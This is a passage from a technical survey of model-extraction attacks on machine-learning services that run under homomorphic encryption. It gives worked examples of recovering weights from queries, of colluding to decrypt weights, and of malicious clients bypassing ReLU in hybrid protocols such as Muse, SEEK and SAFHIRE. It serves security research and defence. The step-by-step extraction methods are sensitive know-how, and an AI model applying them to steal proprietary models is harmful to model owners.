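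Zama's *360 Privacy for Machine Learning* calls black-box attacks "a real concern" when the weights are encrypted. It concludes that encrypting the weights is "not sufficient to ensure the privacy of the model owner" if users can decrypt results without any control on the number of queries. This admission is somewhat more credible because Zama sells FHE tools and has an interest in presenting encrypted weights as a complete solution. Zama also objects to encrypting the weights because multiplying two ciphertexts is orders of magnitude slower than multiplying a ciphertext by a plain number. It recommends arrangement 1 instead, on a machine that the model's owner trusts. The user's privacy does not depend on that trust, and the owner can count the queries without being able to read them.

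If the cloud and a client collude in arrangement 2, the cloud can return encrypted weights instead of an answer, so they do not need a query attack. Sperling and Kulkarni (2025), in *SONNI*, note that this works even when the owner encrypts the weights under its own key and the client encrypts the input under another. The result is encrypted under both keys, so the owner cannot read the client's data by itself. But the owner performs its half of the decryption without seeing the contents, and the client completes the decryption and reads the weights. Sperling and Kulkarni call this the Silver Platter attack. To the owner, it looks the same as normal operation, so the cloud and client can repeat it until they have the whole model.

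Their remedy is to test the cloud's work inside the same ciphertext. The owner places secret test values in some positions of the encrypted input, shuffles the positions, and has the cloud compute a random function of the test values alongside the real prediction. The owner completes its half of the decryption only after the client has shown that the test results are right. For a model with about 32,000 parameters, Sperling and Kulkarni put the chance of failure at 1.51 × 10⁻²⁸, and the test uses 0.2% of the ciphertext's capacity. Without the test, a single reply could be enough to steal a model of that size, since a CKKS ciphertext with common settings holds 32,768 numbers. The test limits the client to one correct answer per query, so the reduction applies again.

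In arrangement 3, a trusted party decrypts the answers for the clients. A hospital ward can still run the attack when a key office decrypts its predictions. If the encrypted inputs also pass through the office, it could notice a ward that submits strange scans. Splitting the key among several offices changes who must cooperate to decrypt, but the ward still reads the same predictions because, as Narasimhan notes, the decrypted output is visible by construction to whoever receives it. Any office could, however, refuse to take part in further decryptions.

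Hybrid inference, arrangement 4, gives the client the same final answer, so the reduction also applies to it. The client also helps compute the intermediate layers, which can leak more information in some protocols.

### Missing and inexact answers

The reduction fails if B cannot obtain the decrypted answer. The cloud cannot obtain it in arrangement 2, and an operator can also keep it from whoever supplied the input by sending it to someone else. For example, a key office might tell the wards nothing about individual scans and publish only a monthly count of suspicious ones.

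Withholding an answer completely is hard because people usually act on predictions. A bank may keep its fraud score secret, but it has to approve or refuse the payment, and the cardholder then learns the decision. This gives an attacker something close to a hard label, though not the logits. Even with only the monthly count, a ward that supplied all the scans could learn the answer for one of them by changing it and comparing the totals.

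An inexact answer weakens the equivalence less. CKKS results always carry some error, and its size varies widely between systems. *DuetFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a largest normalised error of about 5.5 millionths for an encrypted ResNet-20. *NPUFHE* (Ke, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for Ascend chips, reports only 6.43 bits of precision in the decrypted logits, or a largest error of about 0.012. Even with that error, the system's accuracy fell by just 0.2 percentage points, from 92.41% to 92.21%.

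An error of 0.012 in each answer would barely affect the attack on the linear model. The first weight is the difference of two answers, so the client would find a value between 2.976 and 3.024. If the service accepts larger inputs, the query (100, 0) returns about 305, and dividing the difference by 100 shrinks the error to less than 0.0003. Because each encryption adds fresh noise, the client can also reduce the error by repeating a query and averaging the answers. Averaging does not remove the error from approximating the activation functions, but that error is the same every time and is part of M, the function the attacker is trying to copy.

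An operator could deliberately return some wrong answers to make extraction harder. *HE-OFT* cites a bound on how many times more queries extraction needs when the server answers wrongly with probability ρ < 1/2. The bound is 8/(1 − 2ρ)² times a logarithm. Before the logarithm, the factor is 12.5 at ρ = 0.1 and 32 at ρ = 0.25. A service that was wrong a quarter of the time would lose its customers, but a patient attacker could still extract the model.

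### The cost of each query

Slow responses are a more serious obstacle. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) extracted models from unencrypted commercial services, and the time its attacks took depended mainly on how fast the service answered. Amazon took about 100 milliseconds per query and BigML about 500. At Amazon's speed, 5,000 queries take about eight minutes.

Encrypted services are mostly slower, but their speeds vary enormously. For ResNet-20, the 403 seconds per image that Njungle and colleagues reported is near the slow end. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (2026) averaged 8.86 seconds by processing 512 images together, compared with 15.76 seconds in earlier work with the same batch size. Ke and colleagues' NPUFHE took 9.87 seconds on a single accelerator card, compared with 811 seconds on one processor core. Ke and colleagues' DuetFHE stored one image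 in the real part of each encrypted number and another in the imaginary part, and classified both in 0.65 seconds on an RTX 5090, a consumer graphics card.

Language models are much slower. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran the eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on a 128-token input in 366 seconds on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor. Kanpak and Unat (2026), in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding*, kept the whole text-generation loop on the server, including the choice of each token. On the same kind of processor, their run of the much smaller GPT-2 took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and 544 seconds for each token it then generated.

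The table uses these times to show how long an attack would take if one machine ran without a break. The figures exclude the client's encryption and decryption time, and all except the Amazon figure exclude network delays.

| Model | Source | Seconds per query | 5,000 queries | One million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unencrypted service at Amazon, 2016 | *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* | 0.1 | 8 minutes | 28 hours |
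| Small digit classifier, eight images per ciphertext | Ke and colleagues, NPUFHE | 0.02 | 1.7 minutes | 5.5 hours |
| ResNet-20, two images at a time | Ke and colleagues, DuetFHE | 0.326 | 27 minutes | 3.8 days |
| ResNet-20, 512 images at a time | *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* | 8.86 | 12 hours | 103 days |
| ResNet-20, one image at a time | Ke and colleagues, NPUFHE | 9.87 | 14 hours | 114 days |
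| ResNet-20, one image at a time | Njungle and colleagues | 403 | 23 days | 12.8 years |
| BERT-base, a text classifier | Ke and colleagues, DuetFHE | 39.3 | 2.3 days | 1.2 years |
| Llama 3 8B, one pass over 128 tokens | Fan and colleagues | 366 | 21 days | 11.6 years |
| GPT-2 small, prompt and one further token | Kanpak and Unat | 5,174 | 299 days | 164 years |

A commercial service would have more than one machine. A hundred graphics cards running at DuetFHE's speed would process a million queries in less than an hour if the operator let one customer or a group of accounts use all of them.

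Batching helps attackers more if they can fix all their queries in advance, as in the linear example, because they can fill every batch and spread its running time over many queries. An attacker who has to read each answer before choosing the next query must wait for a whole batch to finish each time. In *Towards Deep Encrypted Training*, a batch of 512 takes about 76 minutes, so 5,000 queries made one after another would take nearly nine months. Such an attacker would do better with a service that handles single images quickly.

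For language models, the cost is still a strong deterrent. But Meta has released the weights of Llama 3, so there is no secret model to steal. Fan and colleagues therefore treat the weights as public and aim to protect only the user's prompt.

The slowness of encrypted inference now barely deters attacks on small image classifiers. The earliest encrypted ResNet-20 in Li and colleagues' comparison, from 2022, needed 10,602 seconds per image with 64 processor threads, so a million queries would have taken 336 years. DuetFHE is more than 30,000 times as fast. Part of the gain comes from better hardware and simpler activation functions, but the attacker benefits from all of it. An attacker's queries go through the same computation as a customer's, so the owner cannot speed up the service for customers alone. To keep queries scarce, the owner has to limit them with a quota or a price.

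## Copying a model through its encrypted answers

How tight a quota has to be depends on what the attacker wants. Someone who wants to stop paying for a digit-reading service needs a model that reads digits about as well, even if it has a different number of layers or makes different mistakes. A competitor who wants the weights needs a much closer match, and so does an attacker who plans to search the model offline for inputs that fool it. Both aims count as model extraction, but they require different methods and very different numbers of queries, and the rounding and noise of encrypted inference affect them differently.

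Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, call the two aims task accuracy extraction and fidelity extraction. If the original model classifies a badly written 7 as a 1, a copy built for accuracy should classify it as a 7, but a faithful copy should classify it as a 1. Their standard for a faithful copy is functional equivalence. Two models f and g are (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs S if |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for at least a fraction 1 − δ of the inputs in S. With ε = 0 and δ = 0, the models agree everywhere in S, but their weights may still differ, for example because the neurons are in a different order.

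### Training a copy

An attacker who wants accuracy can use the service as a source of labels:

1. Choose some inputs, such as the attacker's own images, altered versions of them, or random values.
2. Send them to the service and record the answers.
3. Train a new model on the pairs of inputs and answers, using any ordinary training method.
4. If the copy is not good enough, use it to choose better inputs and repeat.

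*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* compared three ways of choosing inputs when the service returns only hard labels. One picks them at random. Another searches along straight lines for places where the label changes, because the copy has to reproduce the boundary between the classes. The adaptive method trains a rough copy, asks the service to label new inputs that the copy is least certain about, and trains again. For linear classifiers with two classes, the adaptive method needed 827 queries on average to agree with the original on more than 99% of test inputs. With more classes, agreement above 99.9% took 26,000 queries on average. For small neural networks with 20 hidden neurons, the other two methods hardly beat random inputs, and 99.16% agreement on test data took 108,200 queries on average.

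Because the adaptive method works in rounds, an attacker can also send each round to an encrypted service as one batch.

### A test on an encrypted service

Chaturvedi and colleagues carried out this kind of attack on a model running under FHE. Their target was a Concrete-ML demonstration application that recognises handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard image dataset. The model had two fully connected layers and a sigmoid activation, with inputs and weights rounded to 4 bits, and it returned only a hard label. Its owner had trained it on 50,000 images, and it classified 96% of test images correctly. The attacker knew the architecture, which made this a grey-box attack, and also had 1,000 correctly labelled images. Providers sometimes hand out such samples so that customers can try the service.

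The attacker produced more training data by altering these 1,000 images and having the service label the results. The attacker rescaled the pixel values to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then added 0.1 to the pixels for the first batch of 1,000 queries, 0.2 for the second, and so on up to 1.0. One version of the attack shifted every pixel, while another shifted only the pixels that formed the digit. The attacker then trained ten copies, starting with the original images plus one batch and adding another batch each time, and kept the most accurate. The copies had four layers and 6-bit values, which made them larger than the victim.

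Chaturvedi and colleagues also attacked two victim models that had undergone adversarial training, in which the owner adds altered images to the training data so that such images no longer fool the model. They wanted to know whether this common defence would also make the models harder to copy.

| Victim and attack | Queries behind the best copy | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary victim, all pixels shifted | 3,000 | 85% |
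| Ordinary victim, only digit pixels shifted | 4,000 | 88% |
| Victim also trained on shifted images with their correct labels | 3,000 | 89% |
| Victim also trained on shifted images with the labels that the ordinary victim gave them | 8,000 | 90% |

Adversarial training did not protect the model, and the copies were even slightly better. Knowing the model's architecture probably helped the attacker little, since the copies had a different one.

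The reported figures differ slightly. The results give 88% with 4,000 queries, the introduction gives 89% with 4,000, and the abstract gives 5,000 queries and a loss of 7%. The 5,000 probably includes the 1,000 images whose labels the attacker already had, because the best copy's training set contained 5,000 images. None of these figures includes the queries used for the rejected copies. Preparing all ten batches took 10,000 queries.

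The copies' accuracy is also hard to compare with the victim's, because Chaturvedi and colleagues measured the victim's 96% on test images and the copies' accuracy on the victim's training set. They used the same measurement to pick the best copy, which a real attacker without that training set could not do. They report how often the copy was right, but not how often it agreed with the victim.

The biggest doubt is how much the queries contributed. Chaturvedi and colleagues report no copy trained on the 1,000 labelled images alone, and MNIST is easy enough that the attacker could train a fair classifier on those images without the service. The altered images may have added little information, because brightening a 7 slightly doesn't change its label, which the attacker already knew. Some may hardly have changed. With the usual mean and standard deviation for MNIST, the rescaled pixels run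 from about −0.42 for black to 2.82 for white. If the 4 bits divide that range evenly, each step is about 0.22, so adding 0.1 to a fully black or white pixel leaves it at the same level after rounding.

Two easy controls would measure how much the queries helped: a copy trained on the 1,000 images alone, and a copy trained on the shifted images with their original labels and no queries. Without these controls, the experiment shows that the whole loop runs through a real FHE framework, as the reduction predicts, but it is weak evidence about how many queries a good copy needs.

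### Solving for the weights

Parameter recovery began with much simpler models. A logistic regression computes a weighted sum t = w·x + b and turns it into a probability p with the sigmoid, p = σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), whose inverse is t = ln(p/(1 − p)). In the 2016 attack described in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, the attacker applies this inverse to each answer to get a linear equation in the unknowns w and b, so d + 1 suitable queries are again enough for a model with d inputs.

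Suppose the secret weights are 0.8 and −0.5 and the constant is 0.2.

- The query (0, 0) returns 0.5498, and ln(0.5498/0.4502) = 0.2, which is the constant.
- The query (1, 0) returns 0.7311, which gives 1.0, so the first weight is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.
- The query (0, 1) returns 0.4256, which gives −0.3, so the second weight is −0.3 − 0.2 = −0.5.

After the inversion, the attacker does the same arithmetic as in the linear example of the previous section. In the 2016 experiments, the attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the original on every input tested, and their probabilities differed from the original's by less than a billionth. The number of queries depends only on the number of features in each input, so training a model on a million records instead of a hundred doesn't make it harder to copy.

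An attacker querying an encrypted service may not even need to invert the sigmoid. Like ReLU, the sigmoid is awkward to compute under BFV or CKKS, so a server may leave that step to the client and return logits, as Kun's fraud detector does. The client then gets the weighted sums directly.

With more than two classes, or with a hidden layer, the equations are no longer linear and the attacker has to solve them numerically. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* reports that this also worked well when the service returned probabilities. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown parameters took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of the test data.

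Decision trees need another method because their answers change in jumps. A tree puts each input through a series of tests that ends at one of its end points, called leaves, and a leaf often has its own confidence score. The attacker identifies the leaf by its score, then changes one input value at a time to find where the answer jumps. In the 2016 experiments, a credit-scoring tree with 26 leaves took 1,722 queries, and a tree for tax data with 318 leaves took about 101,000.

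### Finding where a neuron switches

The output of a network with ReLU activations changes linearly with its input, except at bends where a neuron's weighted sum passes through zero and the neuron switches on or off. Carlini and colleagues recover the weights from these bends. They compare the task to finding a cipher's key with a chosen-plaintext attack. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, and Carlini and colleagues argue that it would be surprising if neural networks withstood them without being designed to.

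A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how the method works:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 × ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) + 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

1. The attacker keeps x₂ at 0 and queries x₁ = 0, 1, 5 and 6. The answers are 3, 6, 38 and 51. The first two lie on the line 3 + 3x₁ and the last two on the line 13x₁ − 27. The lines cross at x₁ = 3, where both give 12. A query at (3, 0) also returns 12, so a single neuron very probably switches there.
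2. At (3, 0), the slope in the x₁ direction jumps from 3 to 13. The change of 10 is the neuron's first weight, 2, times its output weight, 5. The other neuron is on at both sides of the bend, so its contribution cancels.
3. Queries just above and below (3, 0) in the x₂ direction give slopes of 23 and 3. The change of 20 is the second weight, 4, times 5.
4. The two weights are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2. The neuron's sum is zero at (3, 0), so its constant on this scale is −3.

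The attacker writes the neuron as 10 × ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 3), which equals the original 5 × ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) for every input. The original weights inside the ReLU are twice as large, but the attacker cannot discover this by querying the model.

The attacker still has to find out on which side of the bend each neuron is active, because a neuron with all its signs reversed would bend the output at the same place by the same amount. In networks whose layers get narrower, the attacker can usually do this with a few extra queries. Where a layer is wider than the one before it, Carlini and colleagues had to try every combination of signs, and the computation doubled with each additional neuron.

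An attacker who knows the first layer can compute its output for any input and start on the next layer. Inner layers are harder because the attacker cannot set their inputs freely. For a typical input, about half of the neurons in the layer before output zero, which hides the weights attached to them. Carlini and colleagues therefore find several bends caused by the same neuron and combine the partial results. They also have to work out which layer each bend comes from. Repeated attempts to calculate a first-layer neuron's weights give the same result, but the results vary if a bend from a deeper layer is treated as a first-layer one.

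The table gives some of their results. The first column lists the number of inputs, the neurons in each hidden layer and the number of outputs. The last column gives an upper bound on the difference between the copy's answers and the original's.

| Network | Parameters | Queries | Largest error in an answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 2^17.1 (140,000) | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | 2^18.5 (371,000) | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |
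| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 2^19.2 (602,000) | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 2^21.5 (2.97 million) | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The largest of these, a network for MNIST digits, took less than an hour to extract without encryption. The same number of queries would take about 16 hours at about 0.02 seconds per query, the speed of the fastest encrypted digit classifier in the previous section.

Carlini and colleagues conclude that secure inference falsely assumes that a network's outputs do not reveal its weights. However, their attack has demanding conditions. The attacker must know the architecture, be able to send any input, and receive the raw score, and the model must use 64-bit arithmetic and ReLU activations. They considered only the ReLU activations essential and expected later work to relax the other conditions. Some hybrid protocols give the client more than the final score, which makes the weights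 far easier to recover.

That condition excludes many encrypted services, because they replace ReLU with a polynomial, which has no bends. But a shallow polynomial network can be copied by solving linear equations. With d inputs, one hidden layer and the square as its activation, a network computes a polynomial of degree 2, which has (d + 1)(d + 2)/2 coefficients. Each raw score gives one linear equation in those coefficients, so for a 784-pixel image about 308,500 queries determine the whole function, however many neurons the network has. A second squared layer raises the degree to 4 and the number of coefficients to about 16 billion, which is too many for this method to be practical.

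### Hard labels and unknown architectures

Carlini and colleagues wrote in 2020 that returning only the label would easily defeat their attack. But a 2005 attack by Lowd and Meek can copy a linear classifier using only labels. It searches for points on the boundary between two classes and calculates the weights from them. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* found that this attack took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving equations with the model's probabilities.

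For deep networks, the defence lasted about four years. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) describe what followed in *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*. Researchers published the first hard-label version of the attack in 2024. Another group made it run in polynomial time in 2025, and later work recovered some deeper layers. In 2026, Ito, Miura and Todo re-examined how many queries the attack needs, and questioned in their paper's title whether it is "really polynomial". Researchers had already made the version that uses raw scores run in polynomial time in 2024, and have since extended it to deeper networks and some other activation functions.

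In the hard-label attacks, the attacker looks for bends in the boundary between two classes, since they cannot see bends in the score. Suppose the example network reported only whether f is greater than 12. Where the first neuron is off, the boundary is the line x₁ + x₂ = 3. Where it is on, the boundary is 13x₁ + 23x₂ = 39. The two lines meet in a corner at (3, 0), where the neuron switches. An attacker can find the boundary by moving an input back and forth until the label changes, then follow it until it turns. Liu and colleagues call such a corner a dual point, because it lies both on the class boundary and on a neuron's switching point.

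Their own contribution is to remove the need to know the architecture of a convolutional neural network (CNN), the usual type for images. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the image, so each of its neurons responds only to one patch. Existing attacks recover each neuron's weights as a long list with one number per input. Liu and colleagues noticed that the pattern of zeros and repeated values in these lists reveals the design of the layer:

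- If the list has no zeros, the layer is fully connected. If the non-zero weights form a small square, the layer is convolutional, and the size of the square is the size of the kernel.
- The smallest distance between two squares is the stride, the number of pixels by which the kernel moves each time.
- A square cut off at the edge of the image means that the network adds a border of zeros.
- The number of different sets of weights is the number of kernels.
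- Pooling, which merges neighbouring values, also leaves traces. Taking the maximum creates extra bends where two values tie, and taking the average produces blocks of equal numbers.

Liu and colleagues tested this on two small networks from earlier attacks, one a variant of LeNet-5, with raw scores and with hard labels. They recovered the architecture exactly in every case. For one network with raw scores, the complete attack took about 1.46 million queries and 159 seconds, of which recovering the architecture took about 214,000 queries and 17 seconds. The attacker needs those same queries to recover the weights anyway, so keeping the architecture secret adds hardly any work to the attack.

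They also built a third network with a different kernel size, stride or type of pooling in each layer, and recovered its design from raw scores. All these networks have only two or three convolutional layers. ResNet-20, the usual benchmark for encrypted inference, is much deeper and has shortcuts that carry values past some of its layers. Their definition of a CNN does not include such shortcuts. They also did not attack a quantised or encrypted model. Their work makes it unwise to rely on a secret architecture, but it does not yet threaten the larger networks that encrypted services can now run.

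### The effect of limited precision

Finding bends requires very accurate answers. The attacker estimates a slope by querying two nearby points and dividing the difference between the answers by h, the distance between the points. If each answer can be wrong by η, the slope can be wrong by 2η/h. In the two-neuron example, the queries can be a full unit apart. With an error of 0.012 per answer, as in one of the CKKS systems in the previous section, the slopes would be wrong by at most 0.024, tiny compared with jumps of 10 and 20. But in a network with hundreds of neurons, the bends lie close together, and the attacker has to take small steps to avoid crossing several at once. With h = 0.001, the same error could change a slope by 24 and hide the jump. A more precise system with an error of a few millionths would reduce the slope error to about 0.01.

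Errors also grow from layer to layer. Even with 64-bit answers, Carlini and colleagues could at first recover the first layer's weights only to about one part in a million. The error grew to about one part in 10,000 in the second layer, which can be enough to make the attack fail on the third. They got further by adding a refinement step that roughly doubles the number of correct bits in each layer, but that step also depends on finding the bends precisely.

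Averaging repeated answers, which works against a linear model, is too slow here. Averaging n answers with independent errors shrinks the error only by a factor of √n, so reducing an error of 0.012 to a billionth would require repeating every query about 10¹⁴ times.

Quantised services, such as those built with Concrete-ML, return answers without random error, but their rounded inputs prevent the attacker from making the small changes that the method requires. A pixel rounded to 4 bits, for example, has only 16 possible values. The output also moves in steps, jumping at every rounding threshold as well as wherever a neuron switches. The weights are easier to find, however, because each has only 16 possible values, so an attack designed for whole numbers might need much less precision. Researchers have begun to study the question, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis of finite precision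 by Xu, Zhang and Wang.

Attacks on simple models tolerate rounding much better. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* tested equation solving on linear models with several classes after rounding the returned probabilities. Rounding to four or five decimal places had no effect. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, which still did far better than attacks that used only labels. In the logistic example above, rounding to two decimals turns the answers into 0.55, 0.73 and 0.43, which give the attacker weights of 0.79 and −0.48 instead of 0.8 and −0.5. Rounding does more damage to probabilities close to 0 or 1, because an answer of 1.00 has no finite inverse. The attacker can avoid this by choosing inputs that produce probabilities further from 0 and 1.

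Training a copy requires even less precision, because each answer is one training example among thousands and training does not depend on tiny differences in the answers. If the service returns hard labels, an error of 0.012 in each logit can change the label only when the two highest logits are within 0.024 of each other. In the sample run of Kun's fraud detector, they were more than 33 apart. Errors from quantisation or approximate activations do not prevent copying either, because they are part of the function being copied. In the Concrete-ML experiment, the victim model used 4-bit inputs and weights, and Chaturvedi and colleagues gave their copies 6 bits.

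## Protocols that leak more than an unencrypted service

The attacks described so far use only the model's final answers, and they work just as well without encryption. Hybrid inference (arrangement 4) exposes more to an attacker, because the client helps to compute every layer. In many hybrid protocols, a client that breaks the rules can copy the weights more exactly, and with far fewer queries, than it could from an unencrypted service.

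### One layer of hybrid inference

*SEEK* (Chen and Fan, 2022) describes the design that Gazelle and several later protocols share. Each side holds only a random-looking share of each hidden value in the network, and the two shares add up to the value. In this example, a neuron computes 3x − 5 and then applies ReLU. The client's input is 1, and numbers wrap around at 101, so 99 stands for −2.

1. The client encrypts 1 and sends it. The server multiplies the ciphertext by 3 and subtracts 5, which gives an encryption of −2.
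2. The server picks a random mask, 60, subtracts it under encryption and sends the result to the client.
3. The client decrypts −62, which wraps around to 39. The client's share is now 39 and the server's is 60. They add up to 99, or −2.
4. The two sides enter their shares into a garbled circuit, which adds them and applies ReLU. The result is 0, which the circuit splits again with a new mask, 25. The server keeps 25 and the client receives −25, or 76.
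5. The client encrypts 76 and sends it. The server adds 25, obtains an encryption of 0, and starts on the next layer.

After the last layer, the server either sends the client its share of the logits or joins in one more computation that gives the client only a hard label.

This protocol doesn't force the client to enter the 39 it decrypted. Suppose it adds 10 and enters 49. The circuit computes 49 + 60 = 109, which wraps around to 8, and ReLU leaves 8 unchanged. The client's new share is 8 − 25 = −17, which wraps around to 84. The client subtracts the 10 it added, encrypts the resulting 74 and sends it to the server. The server adds 25 and continues with an encryption of 99, which represents −2. The client has bypassed the ReLU without seeing the hidden value.

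The server cannot detect the shift. In step 4 the client obtains its circuit inputs by oblivious transfer, which lets a receiver choose one of two strings without the sender learning which, and in step 5 the server receives only a ciphertext. The same secrecy protects an honest client's data. The security proofs of these protocols are still valid, because they assume a semi-honest client, which would have entered 39.

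### Muse: the network becomes linear

Lehmkuhl and colleagues published this attack in 2021 together with their protocol, Muse. They start by observing that the non-linear layers make a network hard to copy. Without them, the whole network would be one system of linear equations.

The two-neuron network from the previous section shows what a client can do with shifts:

f(x₁, x₂) = 5 × ReLU(2x₁ + 4x₂ − 6) + 3 × ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + 1)

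- The client adds −100 before both ReLUs, which turns both neurons off. The answer is 0, so the output layer has no constant.
- With both neurons still off, the client adds 1 after the first ReLU and the answer is 5. Adding 1 after the second ReLU instead gives 3. These are the two output weights.
- The client leaves the second neuron off and bypasses the first ReLU by adding 100 before it and subtracting 100 after it. The queries (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) return −30, −20 and −10. Dividing by 5 gives −6, −4 and −2, so the constant is −6 and the weights are 2 and 4.
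- The same three queries with the neurons' roles exchanged return 3, 6 and 6. Dividing by 3 gives 1, 2 and 2, so the constant is 1 and both weights are 1.

The client has learned nine numbers from nine queries, without having to search for a bend. It has also recovered the true weights, not just weights that produce the same answers. Chen and Fan call this exact extraction and point out that nobody can achieve it against an unencrypted service.

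A network with more outputs gives more equations per query. According to Chen and Fan, the Muse attack needs 1/n queries per parameter, where n is apparently the number of classes. Lehmkuhl and colleagues report that it needed 22 to 312 times fewer queries than the best black-box attack, that of Carlini and colleagues. The number of queries the Muse attack needs grows with the number of parameters and does not depend on the network's depth. Lehmkuhl and colleagues say in their slides that they attacked networks 100 times deeper than earlier work did. That seems too high, since Chen and Fan list the deepest network attacked as ten layers for Muse and four for Carlini and colleagues.

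### SEEK: hard labels are enough

Muse needs logits to form its equations, but SEEK works even when the service returns only the label of the winning class. The client first looks for an input and a set of shifts at which two classes tie for the highest score, by moving back and forth between two points with different labels. A small change inside the network usually doesn't change the label, but at a tie almost any change decides the winner, so the client can tell whether a shift has affected the rest of the network.

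Suppose a neuron's hidden value before ReLU is 7. At a tie, the client subtracts some amount before the ReLU and adds the same amount back after it:

- With 6, the result is ReLU(7 − 6) + 6 = 7. Nothing further on changes, and the tie remains.
- With 8, the result is ReLU(7 − 8) + 8 = 8. The later layers receive a different value, and the tie breaks.

The client approaches 7 by repeatedly halving the interval between 6 and 8. If the hidden value is negative, say −2, the client only adds a shift before the ReLU, and the output stays at 0 until the shift exceeds 2. To check whether a tie still holds, the client very slightly raises the score of one tied class, then does the same for the other. If the label matches the raised class both times, the tie is intact.

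A client that can obtain hidden values can use them to recover the weights. The client turns off every neuron in the preceding layer with a large negative shift, then writes in its own values after the ReLUs. If these are all zeros, the hidden value of each neuron in the next layer equals that neuron's constant. Changing one of the zeros to 1 adds the weight on that connection to the hidden value. Chen and Fan took the idea from safe-error attacks on hardware, in which an attacker disturbs a chip's calculation and learns a secret from whether the output changes.

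The client can attack each layer separately, so errors do not build up from layer to layer as they did for Carlini and colleagues, and the client can split the work across several accounts. Chen and Fan tested SEEK on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.7 million parameters. SEEK needed 45.8 queries per parameter, with an average error below 0.03%. They ran it on an ordinary PyTorch model and do not report running it through an actual encrypted protocol.

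*Shuffling is Not Enough* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts the total at about 5 × 10⁸ queries, which would take some 17 years at one query per second. If the service returned logits for 1,000 classes instead, Muse's rate of 1/n would reduce the total to about 11,700, provided the arithmetic stayed precise enough at that depth. Returning only the hard label therefore still helps the owner of a hybrid service, because the attack in this example then needs roughly 46,000 times as many queries and a quota could stop it.

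### Showing the client shuffled values

Some hybrid systems avoid garbled circuits by having the client decrypt each layer's output, apply the activation function and encrypt the result again. *Practical and Private Hybrid ML Inference with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Biswas, Chartier and colleagues, 2025) presents one such system, SAFHIRE. It is much faster than an FHE-only system because each decryption removes the noise, so the server never has to bootstrap. On a single thread, the fastest version of SAFHIRE took 114 seconds to run ResNet-20 on one image, while the FHE-only system Orion took 866.5 seconds.

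The client now sees the hidden values, and without further protection it could copy each layer as easily as the linear model in the section on query attacks. Biswas and colleagues say that the hybrid mode of Concrete-ML has this weakness. In SAFHIRE, the server therefore shuffles each layer's outputs before sending them. ReLU acts on each number separately, so the client can apply it to the shuffled outputs, and the server restores the order afterwards. Biswas and colleagues assume that the client may send any input in every round. They argue that the client can at most learn the weights in an unknown order, and that a layer with 512 outputs has 512! possible orders, too many to guess.

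An attacker does not need the neurons' original order, because a copy with its neurons rearranged still computes the same function. The server protects the model by using a new order for every request, which makes it hard to match the numbers in one answer with those in the next.

Kim and Lee examined how much this protects. Because SAFHIRE works with rounded numbers, a layer's true outputs lie on a grid with a known step γ. Correct decryption requires the noise to stay below γ/2, so the client can remove all of it by rounding to the nearest grid point. Kim and Lee prove that d + 1 queries to a layer with d inputs then reveal the exact values in every column of its weight matrix, though not the order within a column. (If the layer has constants, the client sees each weight with a constant already added.)

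Take a layer with two inputs, no constants and three neurons, which compute 2x₁ − x₂, 3x₂ and 5x₁ + x₂. On a grid of whole numbers:

- The query (1, 0) might return 5.2, −0.1 and 1.9. After rounding and sorting, the client knows that the weights on x₁ are 0, 2 and 5.
- The query (0, 1) might return 1.1, 2.8 and −1.3, so the weights on x₂ are −1, 1 and 3.

The client does not yet know which weights belong to the same neuron. Kim and Lee's theorem covers the attack only up to this point, but a query that mixes the inputs would reveal the grouping. The query (1, 10) returns −8, 15 and 30 in some order, and the known weights can produce these numbers in only one way: 2 − 10, 5 + 10 and 0 + 30. The client would then know the whole layer except the order of its neurons. In a real network, the mixed answers must fit within the scheme's range of numbers, and after the first layer the client cannot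 choose which inputs it mixes, because the server reorders them. Biswas and colleagues describe a different attack on the first layer that also recovers every column of weights, all in the same unknown order, but they do not regard it as a serious leak.

The attack needs 5,712 queries for a ResNet-20 with 0.27 million parameters, d + 1 for each of its 21 layers. Kim and Lee ran it on real TFHE ciphertexts and recovered every column without error. They used Zama's Concrete library, whereas Biswas and colleagues had written their own implementation, but the proof does not depend on the software. In simulations, the attack was also exact on eight large image classifiers with up to 58 million parameters and on ViT-B/16, an image model that uses the transformer architecture of today's language models.

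The figure of 5,712 is the number of exchanges with single layers if the order stays fixed while the client probes a layer. If the server reshuffles for every request, the client cannot tell which column it will hit in layers after the first, so it has to keep querying until it has seen them all. Kim and Lee put this at about 5,400 queries for the widest layer, which has 576 inputs. The client can probe every layer in a single request, so about 5,400 requests might be enough for the whole network. At SAFHIRE's best reported time of 25.7 seconds per image, that would take less than two days.

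Even without the order, the values are enough to identify a model. Kim and Lee trained 20 copies of ResNet-20 from different random starting points and could tell all 190 pairs apart. They also fine-tuned 15 models from five of these copies and traced each one back to the copy it came from. A client could use this to find out which public model a service is built on, then download that model and study it directly.

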